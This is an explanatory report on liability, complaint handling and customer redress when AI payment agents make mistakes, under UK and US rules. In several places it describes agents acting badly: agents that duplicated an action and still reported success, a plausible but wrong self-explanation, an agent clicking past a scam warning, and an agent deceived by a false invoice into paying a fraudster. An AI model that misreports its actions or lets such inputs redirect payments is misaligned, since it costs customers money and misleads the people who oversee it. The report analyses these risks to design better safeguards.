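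The second worry looks smaller for errors that a bank can measure. With the earlier figures, a bank that bore the full cost of errors on £500 payments to new payees would lose 0.32% of the amount paid at an error rate of 0.5%, but only 0.064% at an error rate of 0.1%. The higher loss is substantial for a free service, so making the bank pay would give it a good reason to improve the agent before raising its limits.

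### An outside agent exceeds its mandate

In the UK, who bears the loss depends on how the agent connects to the bank. If the agent works through an authorised payment initiation provider and pays £1,800 instead of £180, the bank has to refund the customer first. If the provider is liable, it must then compensate the bank immediately on request. The provider has to prove that its part of the payment process worked correctly. Regulation 93 makes a similar arrangement for defective payments, so the customer doesn't have to find out which company made the mistake.

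This is good for customers, but the provider may have to bear the loss even if it supplied only the connection and an unregulated company built the agent that misread the invoice. The provider would then have to claim against that company under a contract. Ashfords warns that each firm in such a chain may describe itself as a limited technical intermediary, so that every contract places liability on another firm. The firms need to agree who pays before a dispute arises.

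Another rule forbids a payment initiation provider from changing the amount, the recipient or any other feature of a payment that the customer has asked it to initiate. This works well if the customer orders a payment of £180 to a named plumber, but it helps little if the customer asks for the cheapest train ticket, because there is no original amount or recipient to compare the payment with.

Liability is much less clear when a UK customer has given the agent a password. The bank could argue that the payment was authorised because the customer let the agent appear to have full authority. The customer could reply that they never consented to paying £1,800. Even if the payment was unauthorised, the bank could try to show that sharing the password was gross negligence. A customer who had ignored repeated warnings would have a weak case, while one who reasonably believed that the bank allowed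 the agent would have a better one.

Who bears the loss also depends on the type of payment. If the agent made an unauthorised online purchase, the exception for distance contracts would usually protect the customer from the loss even after gross negligence, but it wouldn't cover an ordinary transfer to a friend. The customer could therefore get a full refund for unwanted shoes and nothing for a misdirected transfer of the same amount, even though the agent used the same password for both.

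US law puts most of this risk on the customer, as the $1,800 example showed. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for US retail banks, identifies the access device exception as a central problem. The association warns that a consumer who shares a password or software key with an agent could become liable for everything the agent does beyond its authority.

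The exception may not apply to every agent. A password clearly gives access to an account, but a token may work only for one agent and carry a $200 limit, and the customer can't use it to start a transfer. One could reasonably argue that such a token isn't an access device, and it's unclear whether the customer "furnished" it when the bank issued it. The exception also refers to a person, and software isn't one, so a court would have to decide whether the company behind the agent counts as that person. Customers who run an agent they built themselves have no such company to blame or sue.

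Even if a company made the agent, recovering money from the company may be impractical. People at the association's 2025 symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims against developers, partly because of legal costs. Most online tools also have contracts that require private arbitration and bar class actions.

### A fraudster deceives an outside agent

Suppose a criminal sends a false invoice giving a new account number for a UK customer's plumber, and the customer's outside agent pays £1,800 into that account. If the mandate allowed payments only to the plumber's saved account, the agent exceeded it and the customer has a good claim to a refund. If the mandate allowed the agent to pay any invoice that looked right, the payment was probably authorised. A narrow mandate therefore makes the fraud less likely to succeed and a refund easier to get.

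The UK has a separate scheme for authorised payments. Since October 2024, banks have generally had to reimburse consumers whom criminals trick into sending bank transfers within the UK, and the sending and receiving banks normally split the cost equally. The rules are written for cases where the criminal deceives the consumer, but here the criminal deceived the agent, and the consumer may not have known about the payment. A bank could therefore argue that the scheme doesn't apply. Given the scheme's purpose, the better reading is that it does, because the consumer intended to pay the plumber and a criminal got the money instead. Confirmation from the regulator would help.

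The scheme also excludes consumers who fail to meet the "consumer standard of caution" through gross negligence. Which? argues that this standard may stop making sense when the consumer is no longer the main actor. A bank might treat the use of certain agents as grossly negligent and refuse to pay.

The standard expects consumers to pay attention when their bank warns them about a specific payment. If the bank shows "This account may belong to a scammer" and the agent clicks "continue", the consumer never saw the warning and so didn't ignore it. Which? wants guidance on how using an agent affects the standard. One sensible rule would be to count a warning only if the bank sent it to the customer through a channel that the agent can't answer.

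Some losses would fall outside the scheme even with better guidance. Which? notes that investment scam victims were reimbursed in only 50% of cases in 2024, because many had sent money abroad or to cryptocurrency wallets. An agent that can search worldwide for the best return could send money to the same places.

In the US, who bears the loss depends on what the criminal did. If the criminal used a token stolen from the agent, someone without authority made the transfer, and the customer should have the normal protection. The exception also doesn't apply to an access device that a criminal obtained from the consumer by fraud or robbery. But if the criminal only persuaded the agent to pay, the customer probably bears the loss, because the transfer came from an agent the customer had given access to. The two crimes could look identical on the customer's statement, so the customer would need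 the agent company's records to tell them apart.

### Credit cards and Section 75

When the money comes from credit, regulation 64 replaces most of the UK refund rules described above with section 83 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974. Under section 83, a customer isn't liable for someone else's use of the credit unless that person was acting, or is treated by law as acting, as the customer's agent. Parliament wrote this about human agents. If an AI agent goes beyond its instructions, the card company and the customer could each argue that the word "agent" supports their side.

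Under Section 75 of the same Act, if a customer uses a credit card to buy something that costs over £100 and up to £30,000, and the seller breaks the contract or misrepresents the product, the card company is jointly liable with the seller. This helps the customer if the seller goes bankrupt. The liability depends on a direct chain linking the customer (debtor), the card company (creditor) and the seller (supplier).

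Which? warns that a shopping agent could break this chain. If the agent's company sits between the customer and the seller, the card company may deny any obligation, as can already happen with some PayPal payments. Suppose a customer's agent buys a £900 sofa that never arrives. If the agent used the customer's card on the shop's own website, the chain looks intact. If the agent's company charged the card and then paid the shop itself, the card company has a good argument that the chain is broken, because the customer paid the agent's company rather than the shop. The customer might not know how the payment was made.

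Like a chargeback, Section 75 generally doesn't help if the agent orders the wrong sofa and the shop delivers it as ordered. The shop has kept its side of the contract, so the card company has no liability to share.

A separate rule for US credit cards caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but the cap doesn't apply if the user had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear whether letting an agent make purchases gives it such authority. The major card networks go beyond the law by promising customers zero liability for unauthorised payments, but this promise also depends on whether the payment was unauthorised.

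### Whether banks can shift the loss by contract

Several US banks have changed their terms so that customers are responsible for what outside agents do. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't allow an agreement to waive a consumer's rights under it. The new terms probably change little when an agent uses a password the customer gave it, because the access device exception already puts the loss on the customer.

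The terms matter more where they go further than the exception. A bank couldn't rely on them to hold a customer liable for transfers an agent makes after the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that agent's transfers. It would also have trouble relying on them if a criminal had tricked the customer into giving away the password. The outcome is harder to predict when the agent uses a limited token. If a court decided that such a token isn't an access device, a term treating every transfer made with it as authorised could be an unlawful waiver.

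UK banks have even less freedom to limit customers' protections by contract. The regulations let a bank agree with larger businesses that certain protections won't apply, including the rules on proof and on the customer's share of the loss, but not with consumers, charities or the smallest businesses. Many of the sole traders who use an assistant like Starling's therefore have the same protection as consumers, while a company with 50 staff may have less, depending on its contract.

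A UK bank can still define how customers give consent, because the regulations require the bank and customer to agree on a procedure. The bank's terms can probably treat any tap in the app as approval of the displayed payment. But a court or ombudsman would have good reason to reject a term that treats everything an agent does as the customer's wish, because it would make the mandate's limits pointless.

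### Proposals for clearer rules

HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) acknowledges that the 2017 regulations came before this kind of AI and "may not fully facilitate" it. Its chapter on agentic payments asks for views on the liability rules but doesn't propose who should pay.

Other parts of the consultation could affect who bears the loss. The government is considering moving detailed requirements from legislation into the FCA's rulebook, which the regulator can change more quickly. It may keep key consumer rights in law, and the right to a refund should be one of them. The government also intends to give payment initiation providers a new right of access for variable recurring payments, possibly by requiring banks to accept a mandate for a series of payments. This would give outside agents a better means of access than passwords, but it would also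 lead to more payments where it could be unclear what the customer consented to.

In a separate plan for AI in finance, the Treasury gave "high" priority to a framework that clearly assigns accountability when agents make payments, according to Pinsent Masons. The Treasury wants industry to lead on standards and is open to legislation. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at the firm, says that under any new rule, people will have to work out whether the agent exceeded its authority before they can allocate the loss. Better mandates and records would help them do that under any law.

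Which? wants firms that offer agents to state clearly that they are liable for fraudulent transactions the agents carry out, and to make it easy for customers to report them. It also asks the FCA to compare new business models with existing protections before gaps appear. Holding the provider liable is the simplest approach for consumers, but it would work better for a bank's own agent than for one from a small foreign developer that might be unable to pay.

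The Consumer Bankers Association wants the industry to consider private rules that bind everyone involved, including developers, shops and banks. It thinks that immediate changes to the law are unlikely and may be unnecessary. Its paper also lists ideas from the symposium:

| Idea | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| License agent providers | Let US states check providers and require bonds to cover customers' losses | Similar licences for payment firms can take two years and cost $1 million |
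| Create a formal dispute process | Let customers see and challenge the data behind an agent's decision | It could be slow, and developers may resist disclosure |
| Ban kickbacks | Stop providers from taking money to steer agents towards certain shops | It addresses disloyal agents, not mistaken ones |
| Certify agents | Allow only agents that meet a standard to use major payment networks | Those who write the standard may put their own interests first |
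| Pass new legislation | Place duties on the people or companies that build agents | Only a small minority at the symposium supported it |

Banks have an obvious interest in rules that make developers share the cost, but the proposal has a good precedent. The card networks' zero-liability promises helped persuade people to use cards. Shops pay for that protection through card fees, however, and most bank transfers have no comparable fee. Private rules for agents would therefore need another source of money, such as a charge on agent companies or compulsory insurance. The association also warns that agents may choose newer payment systems, such as stablecoins, because these are cheaper. Customers could then lose protection without choosing to.

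Mills argues that a bank that can't clearly assign liability for a loss caused by an outside agent will rationally ask the customer to confirm every step instead of relying on the authority the customer gave in advance. The customer then gets little benefit from having an agent.

Constantly asking customers to confirm payments also shifts losses onto them, because a payment the customer has approved is much harder to call unauthorised. Yet Hossain and colleagues found that people sometimes approve unsafe actions even when the request is clear. If approval always determined who pays, a bank could reduce its own losses by adding more requests, including ones that customers no longer read. A bank should therefore remain liable if its own agent put the wrong payee or amount on the approval screen, unless the customer had clear information that it was wrong and knowingly went ahead.

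## Investigating errors and compensating customers

Who pays for a mistake often depends on facts that the payment itself doesn't show, such as whether the customer asked for £180 or £1,800. The bank has to establish those facts before it can decide what it owes, and then find out whether the same fault has harmed other customers. (Numbers in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source.)

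### Tracing one mistake

To find out why a customer's agent moved £1,600 into savings instead of £350, an investigator checks each stage of the instruction, from the customer's words to the final transfer.

| Question | Record to check | A possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| What did the customer say? | The original words | The software misheard a spoken request |
| What mandate did the bank store? | The mandate, and the restatement the customer approved | The mandate left out upcoming bills |
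| What did the agent read? | The replies from its tools, exactly as it received them | The list of bills was incomplete |
| What did the agent propose? | The tool call | The agent had the right facts and ignored them |
| What did the bank check? | The result of each check, and the rule behind it | The checkpoint didn't apply a £500 limit |
| What did the bank send? | The booking, and any reply from the payment route | The bank made the transfer twice |

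The same £1,600 transfer could result from several of these faults, and each needs a different repair. A better model won't help if the mandate never mentioned bills. If the tool returns only the first 20 bills, every customer with more than 20 is at risk. The investigator should also keep looking after finding one fault, because if the agent ignored the bills, a checkpoint that should have stopped the transfer may have failed too.

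The records have to show what information was available to the agent when it acted. If a company set up a direct debit an hour after the transfer, the agent didn't overlook it, even though it appears on today's list of direct debits.

### Two histories with the same transaction record

A list of payments can't always show whether the bank did what it had authorised. Kurz and colleagues demonstrate this with a hypothetical payment of 60 units that depends on an unconfirmed fact. For example, the bank might not know whether an invoice is genuine.

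The bank can settle the question with a fast check, which takes two units of time and four of staff effort, or by asking for clarification, which takes six units of time and one of staff effort. Both meet the deadline of eight time units. The bank would choose the fast check under a rule that puts the customer first, and clarification under a rule that puts saving staff effort first.

| | First history | Second history |
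|---|---|---|
| Priority the bank authorised | Bank first | Customer first |
| Priority the software received | Bank first | Bank first |
| What the software did | Asked for clarification | Asked for clarification |
| Favourable answer arrives | Time 6 | Time 6 |
| Approval renewed | Time 7 | Time 7 |
| Payment committed | 60 units at time 10 | 60 units at time 10 |
| Did the software follow the rule it received? | Yes | Yes |
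| Did it follow the rule the bank authorised? | Yes | No |

In the second history, an error reversed the priority on its way to the software. The customer waited four units of time longer than necessary for an answer, which could matter if a late fee was building up. Both transaction records contain the same amount, time and result.

To tell the histories apart, an investigator needs a record of the priority the bank had authorised when the software made its choice, and of any approved change. Without these records, nobody can tell which history is correct, and the bank should give the customer the benefit of the doubt because it failed to keep the evidence.

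An outcome record therefore has to hold much more than the payment:

- the customer's request, and the people and software that acted on it
- the authorised mandate and the rule the software actually applied, with the version of each
- the bank's policy and the versions of the model, tools and prompts
- the evidence and options the agent had, and the reason recorded for its choice
- the result of each check at commitment, including approvals, limits and revocations
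- the decision to pay or hold, and any money the bank reserved
- the messages the bank sent afterwards and the replies it received

The bank must also remain able to retrieve the evidence, including any linked documents such as invoices. UK customers can generally complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service up to six years after an event, or later if they only recently had reason to know about it, so a bank that deleted its records after a year would be unable to answer many complaints.

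Kurz and colleagues tested whether someone could recover five facts from each of 47 simulated records, or 235 facts. The complete records yielded all 235, but only 94 could be recovered without the part written at commitment. The size of that drop reflects the design, which stored three of the five facts in that part. The test also used a digital fingerprint to detect altered records, but a fingerprint can't show that a record was accurate when it was written. The bank's own software should therefore write the record as each step happens, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it.

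### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

If an investigator asked the agent why it moved £1,600, the agent would probably give a clear, apologetic and plausible answer, but the answer might be wrong.

A language model explains a past action by continuing the text in front of it. It has no separate memory of the calculation behind last week's transfer. If the log shows a large transfer followed by a failed card payment, "I overlooked your card bill" is a natural continuation, even if the cause was a tool that never returned the bill. The bank may also have updated the model since the transfer, in which case a different model is explaining the decision.

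Agents' reports can be wrong even immediately after a task. Li found that agents that had duplicated an action usually reported success. Notes that an agent writes before acting are more useful, because the outcome can't influence them, but they can still omit what determined the choice.

The agent's explanation can still give investigators a lead. If the explanation is that a bill was missing, the investigator can check the tool's stored reply. The bank can then rerun the same version of the agent on the stored inputs in a test system. Suppose the agent proposes £1,600 in 18 of 20 runs with the original bill list, and £350 in all 20 runs once staff add the missing bills. That would be good evidence that the incomplete list caused the error, and it doesn't depend on the agent's explanation.

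### Complaint deadlines in the UK and the US

The investigation has to fit within the legal deadlines. The table shows them for a complaint that arrives on Monday 1 March 2027, allowing for the Easter holidays in England.

| Country and step | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UK: settle the complaint informally | Three business days | 4 March |
| UK: final response on a payment | 15 business days | 22 March |
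| UK: the same, in exceptional circumstances | 35 business days | 21 April |
| UK: response to most other complaints | Eight weeks | 26 April |
| US: decide whether an error occurred | 10 business days | 15 March |
| US: the same, if the bank credits the money meanwhile | 45 calendar days | 15 April |

The FCA's *DISP 1 Treating complainants fairly* sets out the UK rules on handling complaints. The bank must accept complaints free of charge and should let customers make them by any reasonable means. A customer who types "you've moved too much and my bill bounced" to the agent has arguably complained, so the agent should pass the message to the complaints team instead of only apologising. The bank must then investigate competently and impartially, explain its decision clearly, and offer redress where appropriate.

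The bank must promptly acknowledge the complaint in writing and say when it will reply. The FCA's *DISP 1.6 Complaints time limit rules* allow the bank 35 business days only if reasons beyond its control prevent an earlier answer, and it must still explain the delay within the first 15. A slow search through the bank's own logs is unlikely to count as such a reason. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment much sooner, regardless of these deadlines. EU law sets the same limits for payment complaints.

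A complaint that the agent changed an address may fall under the eight-week limit. If the same complaint also concerns a payment, the bank can split it or answer everything by the earlier deadline. Answering everything together is kinder to the customer, who probably sees the two problems as one mistake.

The final response must accept the complaint, offer redress without accepting the complaint, or reject it with reasons. It must also tell the customer about the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers. The customer normally has six months from the final response to refer the complaint to the ombudsman. If the bank settles the complaint within three business days and the customer accepts, a shorter written notice is enough, but it must still mention the ombudsman.

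The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Time limits for businesses* puts complaints about fraud and scams under the 15-day limit too. TLT's *FOS confirms major overhaul of the complaints process* (2026) reports that the ombudsman's new rules on dismissing complaints, and its amended test of what is "fair and reasonable", took effect on 1 October. Banks should therefore be careful about relying on older decisions when they assess a complaint about an agent.

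In the US, Regulation E sets the deadlines, which the CFPB publishes with official commentary in *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*. The customer can report an error by phone or in writing, up to 60 days after the bank sends the statement that first shows it. The bank can ask for written confirmation but can't wait for it before investigating.

Suppose a customer reports on 1 March that the bank's own agent paid $1,800 instead of $180. If the bank can't reach a decision by 15 March, it can take until 15 April, provided it first credits the disputed $1,620, plus any interest due. It must tell the customer about this provisional credit within two business days and let the customer spend it. The bank must correct any error within one business day of finding it and report the result within three business days of finishing the investigation. Longer limits apply to new accounts, debit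 card purchases in shops and transfers started abroad.

If the bank decides that no error occurred, it must explain why in writing and, if the customer asks, provide the documents it relied on. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*, those documents must be understandable, with any codes explained, so a raw log of tool calls would not qualify. When the bank takes back a provisional credit, it must honour certain payments for five business days without charging for the resulting overdraft.

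A payment instruction for $1,800 can look normal even if the agent misread the invoice before writing it. Under the official commentary to Regulation E, a bank investigating certain payments to third parties can't look only at the payment instruction if other information in its records could help. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) notes that the relevant information can include records held by the bank's service providers. For an agent, that could mean the company that supplies the model. Benton, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, also suggests that banks retest a sample of denied claims. This would be particularly useful for agents, because staff may reject a claim after seeing only that the payment matched the instruction.

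*Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, published in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, reports that examiners have found some banks issuing provisional credits late, without interest, or not at all.

### What to pay one customer

Redress should put the customer where they would have been without the error. This is the first of nine principles in *Consumer remediation* (2022), a guide from the Australian financial regulator, ASIC. The guide doesn't bind UK or US banks, but it is more specific than the UK guidance and fits agent errors well.

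In the savings example, suppose the bank has already moved the £1,250 back, but too late to save the £300 card payment. The customer could still be owed:

| Harm | Redress | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | None, because the £1,250 is back | £0 |
| Fee | The card company's late fee | £12.00 |
| Interest | £300 at 24% a year for 15 days | £2.96 |
| Credit file | Removal of any missed-payment mark | No payment if the bank acts in time |
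| Distress and inconvenience | A payment for the worry and the phone calls | £75.00 |
| Total | | £89.96 |

Refunding only the bank's own charges would leave out the £12 charged by another creditor. Regulation E requires US banks to refund fees they imposed themselves, but ASIC also tells firms to consider charges by other creditors. A bank that wants to repair the harm should cover both kinds of charge.

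Lost interest depends on what the customer would have done with the money. If an agent sends £3,000 to a stranger and the bank replaces it after 30 days, a customer whose savings earn 4% has lost £9.86, while one who would have paid off a credit card charging 24% has lost £59.18. When the bank can't tell what the customer would have done, ASIC recommends assumptions that favour the customer and allow for compound interest. The bank should show interest separately from the refund because the two can be taxed differently.

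Damage to a credit file can outlast the other losses, because a missed payment normally stays on a UK file for six years. If a card company reported the missed payment, the customer's bank can't remove the record on its own. The bank should write to the card company accepting responsibility, then check that the record has been removed. In a hypothetical example from ASIC, a lender wrongly reports missed payments and a customer is refused a car loan, which delays their start in a new job. The lender corrects the file, refunds the fees and pays extra for the inconvenience.

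The amount for distress is the least exact part of the compensation. The Financial Ombudsman Service generally awards less than £100 for a small one-off error and £100 to £300 for a mistake that takes reasonable effort to sort out. The £75 would therefore suit a customer who made two calls and was upset for a morning, but it would be too little for someone who missed a rent payment and spent weeks dealing with a landlord.

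### When one complaint reveals a wider fault

A single complaint can be the first sign of an error affecting thousands of people. UK rules require banks to look for causes that complaints have in common, consider whether those causes also affect other products, and correct them where reasonable. If customers who haven't complained may have lost out, the bank should consider contacting and compensating them.

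The FCA's *Good and Poor Practice on identifying and rectifying harm* (2026) describes firms that set the scope of remediation too narrowly. One insurer first included only customers from the date it noticed a software error, then extended the exercise when it found that the error had started earlier. Another firm left out former customers without trying to contact them. When an agent makes errors, the bank can start from the release date of the faulty version, but staff should also sample transfers made under the previous version, because the update may have made an old fault more common instead of creating a new one.

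The fault may also affect other tasks. An agent that overlooks bills when it calculates savings could make the same mistake when a customer asks it to put spare money towards a credit card.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, in a case that didn't involve agents, sold farming businesses a package of accounts and loans but for years failed to give many of them the fee waivers and interest rate benefits it had promised. The bank repaid customers, and in 2020 a court fined it A$5 million. ASIC cites the judgment, *ASIC v Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, to support its view that a firm may break the law by lacking adequate systems to deliver what it promised or to detect failures. A promised discount is easier to check than an agent's reading of a sentence, but in both cases the bank holds the data that would reveal the error, and many customers have no reason to look for it.

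### 42,000 transfers under a faulty version

Suppose a new version of the agent makes 42,000 savings transfers, one per customer, before the bank withdraws that version. In 3% of the transfers, it overlooks upcoming bills and moves too much money, affecting 1,260 customers. A bill payment then fails for 210 of them. The other 1,050 move money back in time or use an overdraft.

The bank should use ordinary software, rather than another language model, to find the 1,260 transfers that were too large. The software can recalculate the right amount for each transfer from the stored mandate, balance and bills. Staff then need to test the 40,740 transfers that the software classed as correct, in case it made the same mistakes as the agent. If they check 300 at random and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, but that could still mean up to about 407 customers. Checking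 3,000 without finding an error would lower that limit to about 41.

The redress calculation assumes that the bank has already returned or offered to return the excess savings, and that:

- each customer with a failed bill gets £12 for a late fee, £3 for interest and £75 for distress
- 30 of those 210 customers also have a missed payment on their credit file, and get another £150
- each of the other 1,050 gets £10 for the inconvenience
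- 350 of the 1,050 were £200 overdrawn for ten days at 36.5% a year, which cost them £2 each

The first group is owed 210 × £90 + 30 × £150 = £23,400. The second is owed 1,050 × £10 + 350 × £2 = £11,200. The total is £34,600.

Suppose the bank compensates only customers who complain, and that 40% of customers whose bill payment failed complain, compared with 2% of the rest. For simplicity, assume that the size of a customer's loss doesn't affect how likely they are to complain within each group.

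| | Failed bill | No failed bill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers affected | 210 | 1,050 | 1,260 |
| Customers who complain | 84 | 21 | 105 |
| Customers missed | 126 | 1,029 | 1,155 |
| Redress owed | £23,400 | £11,200 | £34,600 |
| Redress paid to those who complain | £9,360 | £224 | £9,584 |
| Redress missed | £14,040 | £10,976 | £25,016 |

The bank would pay less than 28% of what it owes. The people it missed would include 18 with a false mark on their credit file, who might discover it only when a lender turned them down. The bank would also estimate its agent's error rate at 0.25%, based on 105 complaints from 42,000 transfers, when the true rate is 3%.

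Regulation E's procedures and deadlines for resolving errors start when a customer reports one, and they don't apply when the bank discovers and corrects an error itself. A US bank therefore has to set its own timetable for correcting errors that customers never noticed.

### Paying people who haven't asked

The bank knows who the 1,260 customers are and can pay most of them directly into their accounts. ASIC says firms should include affected customers automatically rather than ask them to opt in. The FCA allows either approach but warns that people may fail to opt in because they are unaware, put it off or are vulnerable. ASIC's approach is better here because a customer who has to claim £12 may reasonably decide it isn't worth the trouble.

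The FCA criticises a firm that refused to pay compensation below £250 without analysing who would be affected. In this example, the largest payment to any customer is £240, so the same threshold would cut the bill from £34,600 to nothing. ASIC accepts a threshold of A$5, but only for former customers, and the money goes to charity instead.

The case for paying £10 to the 700 customers who had no financial loss is weaker. The FCA describes an insurer whose pricing error lasted one day and barely changed what customers paid. The insurer fixed the error, wrote to those affected and invited complaints instead of paying everyone. The FCA considers this good practice. A bank could do the same for the 700, but it should still return the £2 in overdraft interest that each of the other 350 paid.

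Assessing every customer individually could cost more than the redress. At £30 a case, 1,260 assessments would cost £37,800. The bank can save most of that by assuming that every failed bill led to a £12 fee, even though some companies charge nothing. Such assumptions are fair only if they err in the customer's favour. In one of ASIC's hypothetical examples, an insurer doesn't know what interest customers paid on their credit cards, so it applies the highest rate available at the time.

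A standard payment will still be too low for some customers, such as one who lost a mortgage offer. The letter should therefore explain what happened, how the bank calculated the payment, and how to claim for a larger loss, and it should mention the ombudsman. The FCA describes a firm that sent customers to a helpline whose staff had never heard of the problem, a failure that a short briefing would have prevented.

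Banks may also be slow to extend a review far enough back. Money Management's *ASIC review identifies licensees remediation problems* reports that some large Australian firms required unnecessary approvals before a review could go back more than a certain number of years. A bank with a new agent has little history to search, so for now it has no such reason to delay.

The bank must also decide whether to tell its regulator. The FCA says this is likely to be necessary when a firm finds a systemic problem and decides to offer redress to the customers affected.

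### Fixing the cause and checking the fix

Finding that the model misread the request doesn't explain why the error reached 1,260 people. ASIC tells firms to ask why and how a failure happened, and warns that it may have several causes. Here, the new version might have shortened long lists of bills to save computing time, the bank's tests might have included no customer with a long list, and the checkpoint might have compared transfers with the mandate's limits but not with upcoming bills. If the bank corrects only the shortened lists, the next fault of this kind will get through the same tests and checkpoint.

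To check the repair, the bank can run all 42,000 stored requests through the corrected version in a test system. The corrected version should fix the 1,260 wrong transfers without introducing errors into the 40,740 that were right. Staff should run the 1,260 requests several times and add similar ones that the developers haven't seen. After release, they should monitor the rate of failed bill payments.

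Staff should confirm that the compensation arrived, because payments to closed accounts can bounce. They should also check the 30 credit files again a month or two later, because a credit agency may reload the false mark from an old file. When they correct the affected mandates, they should attach the correction to the original outcome records. If they overwrite those records, nobody will be able to show later what went wrong or why the bank paid.
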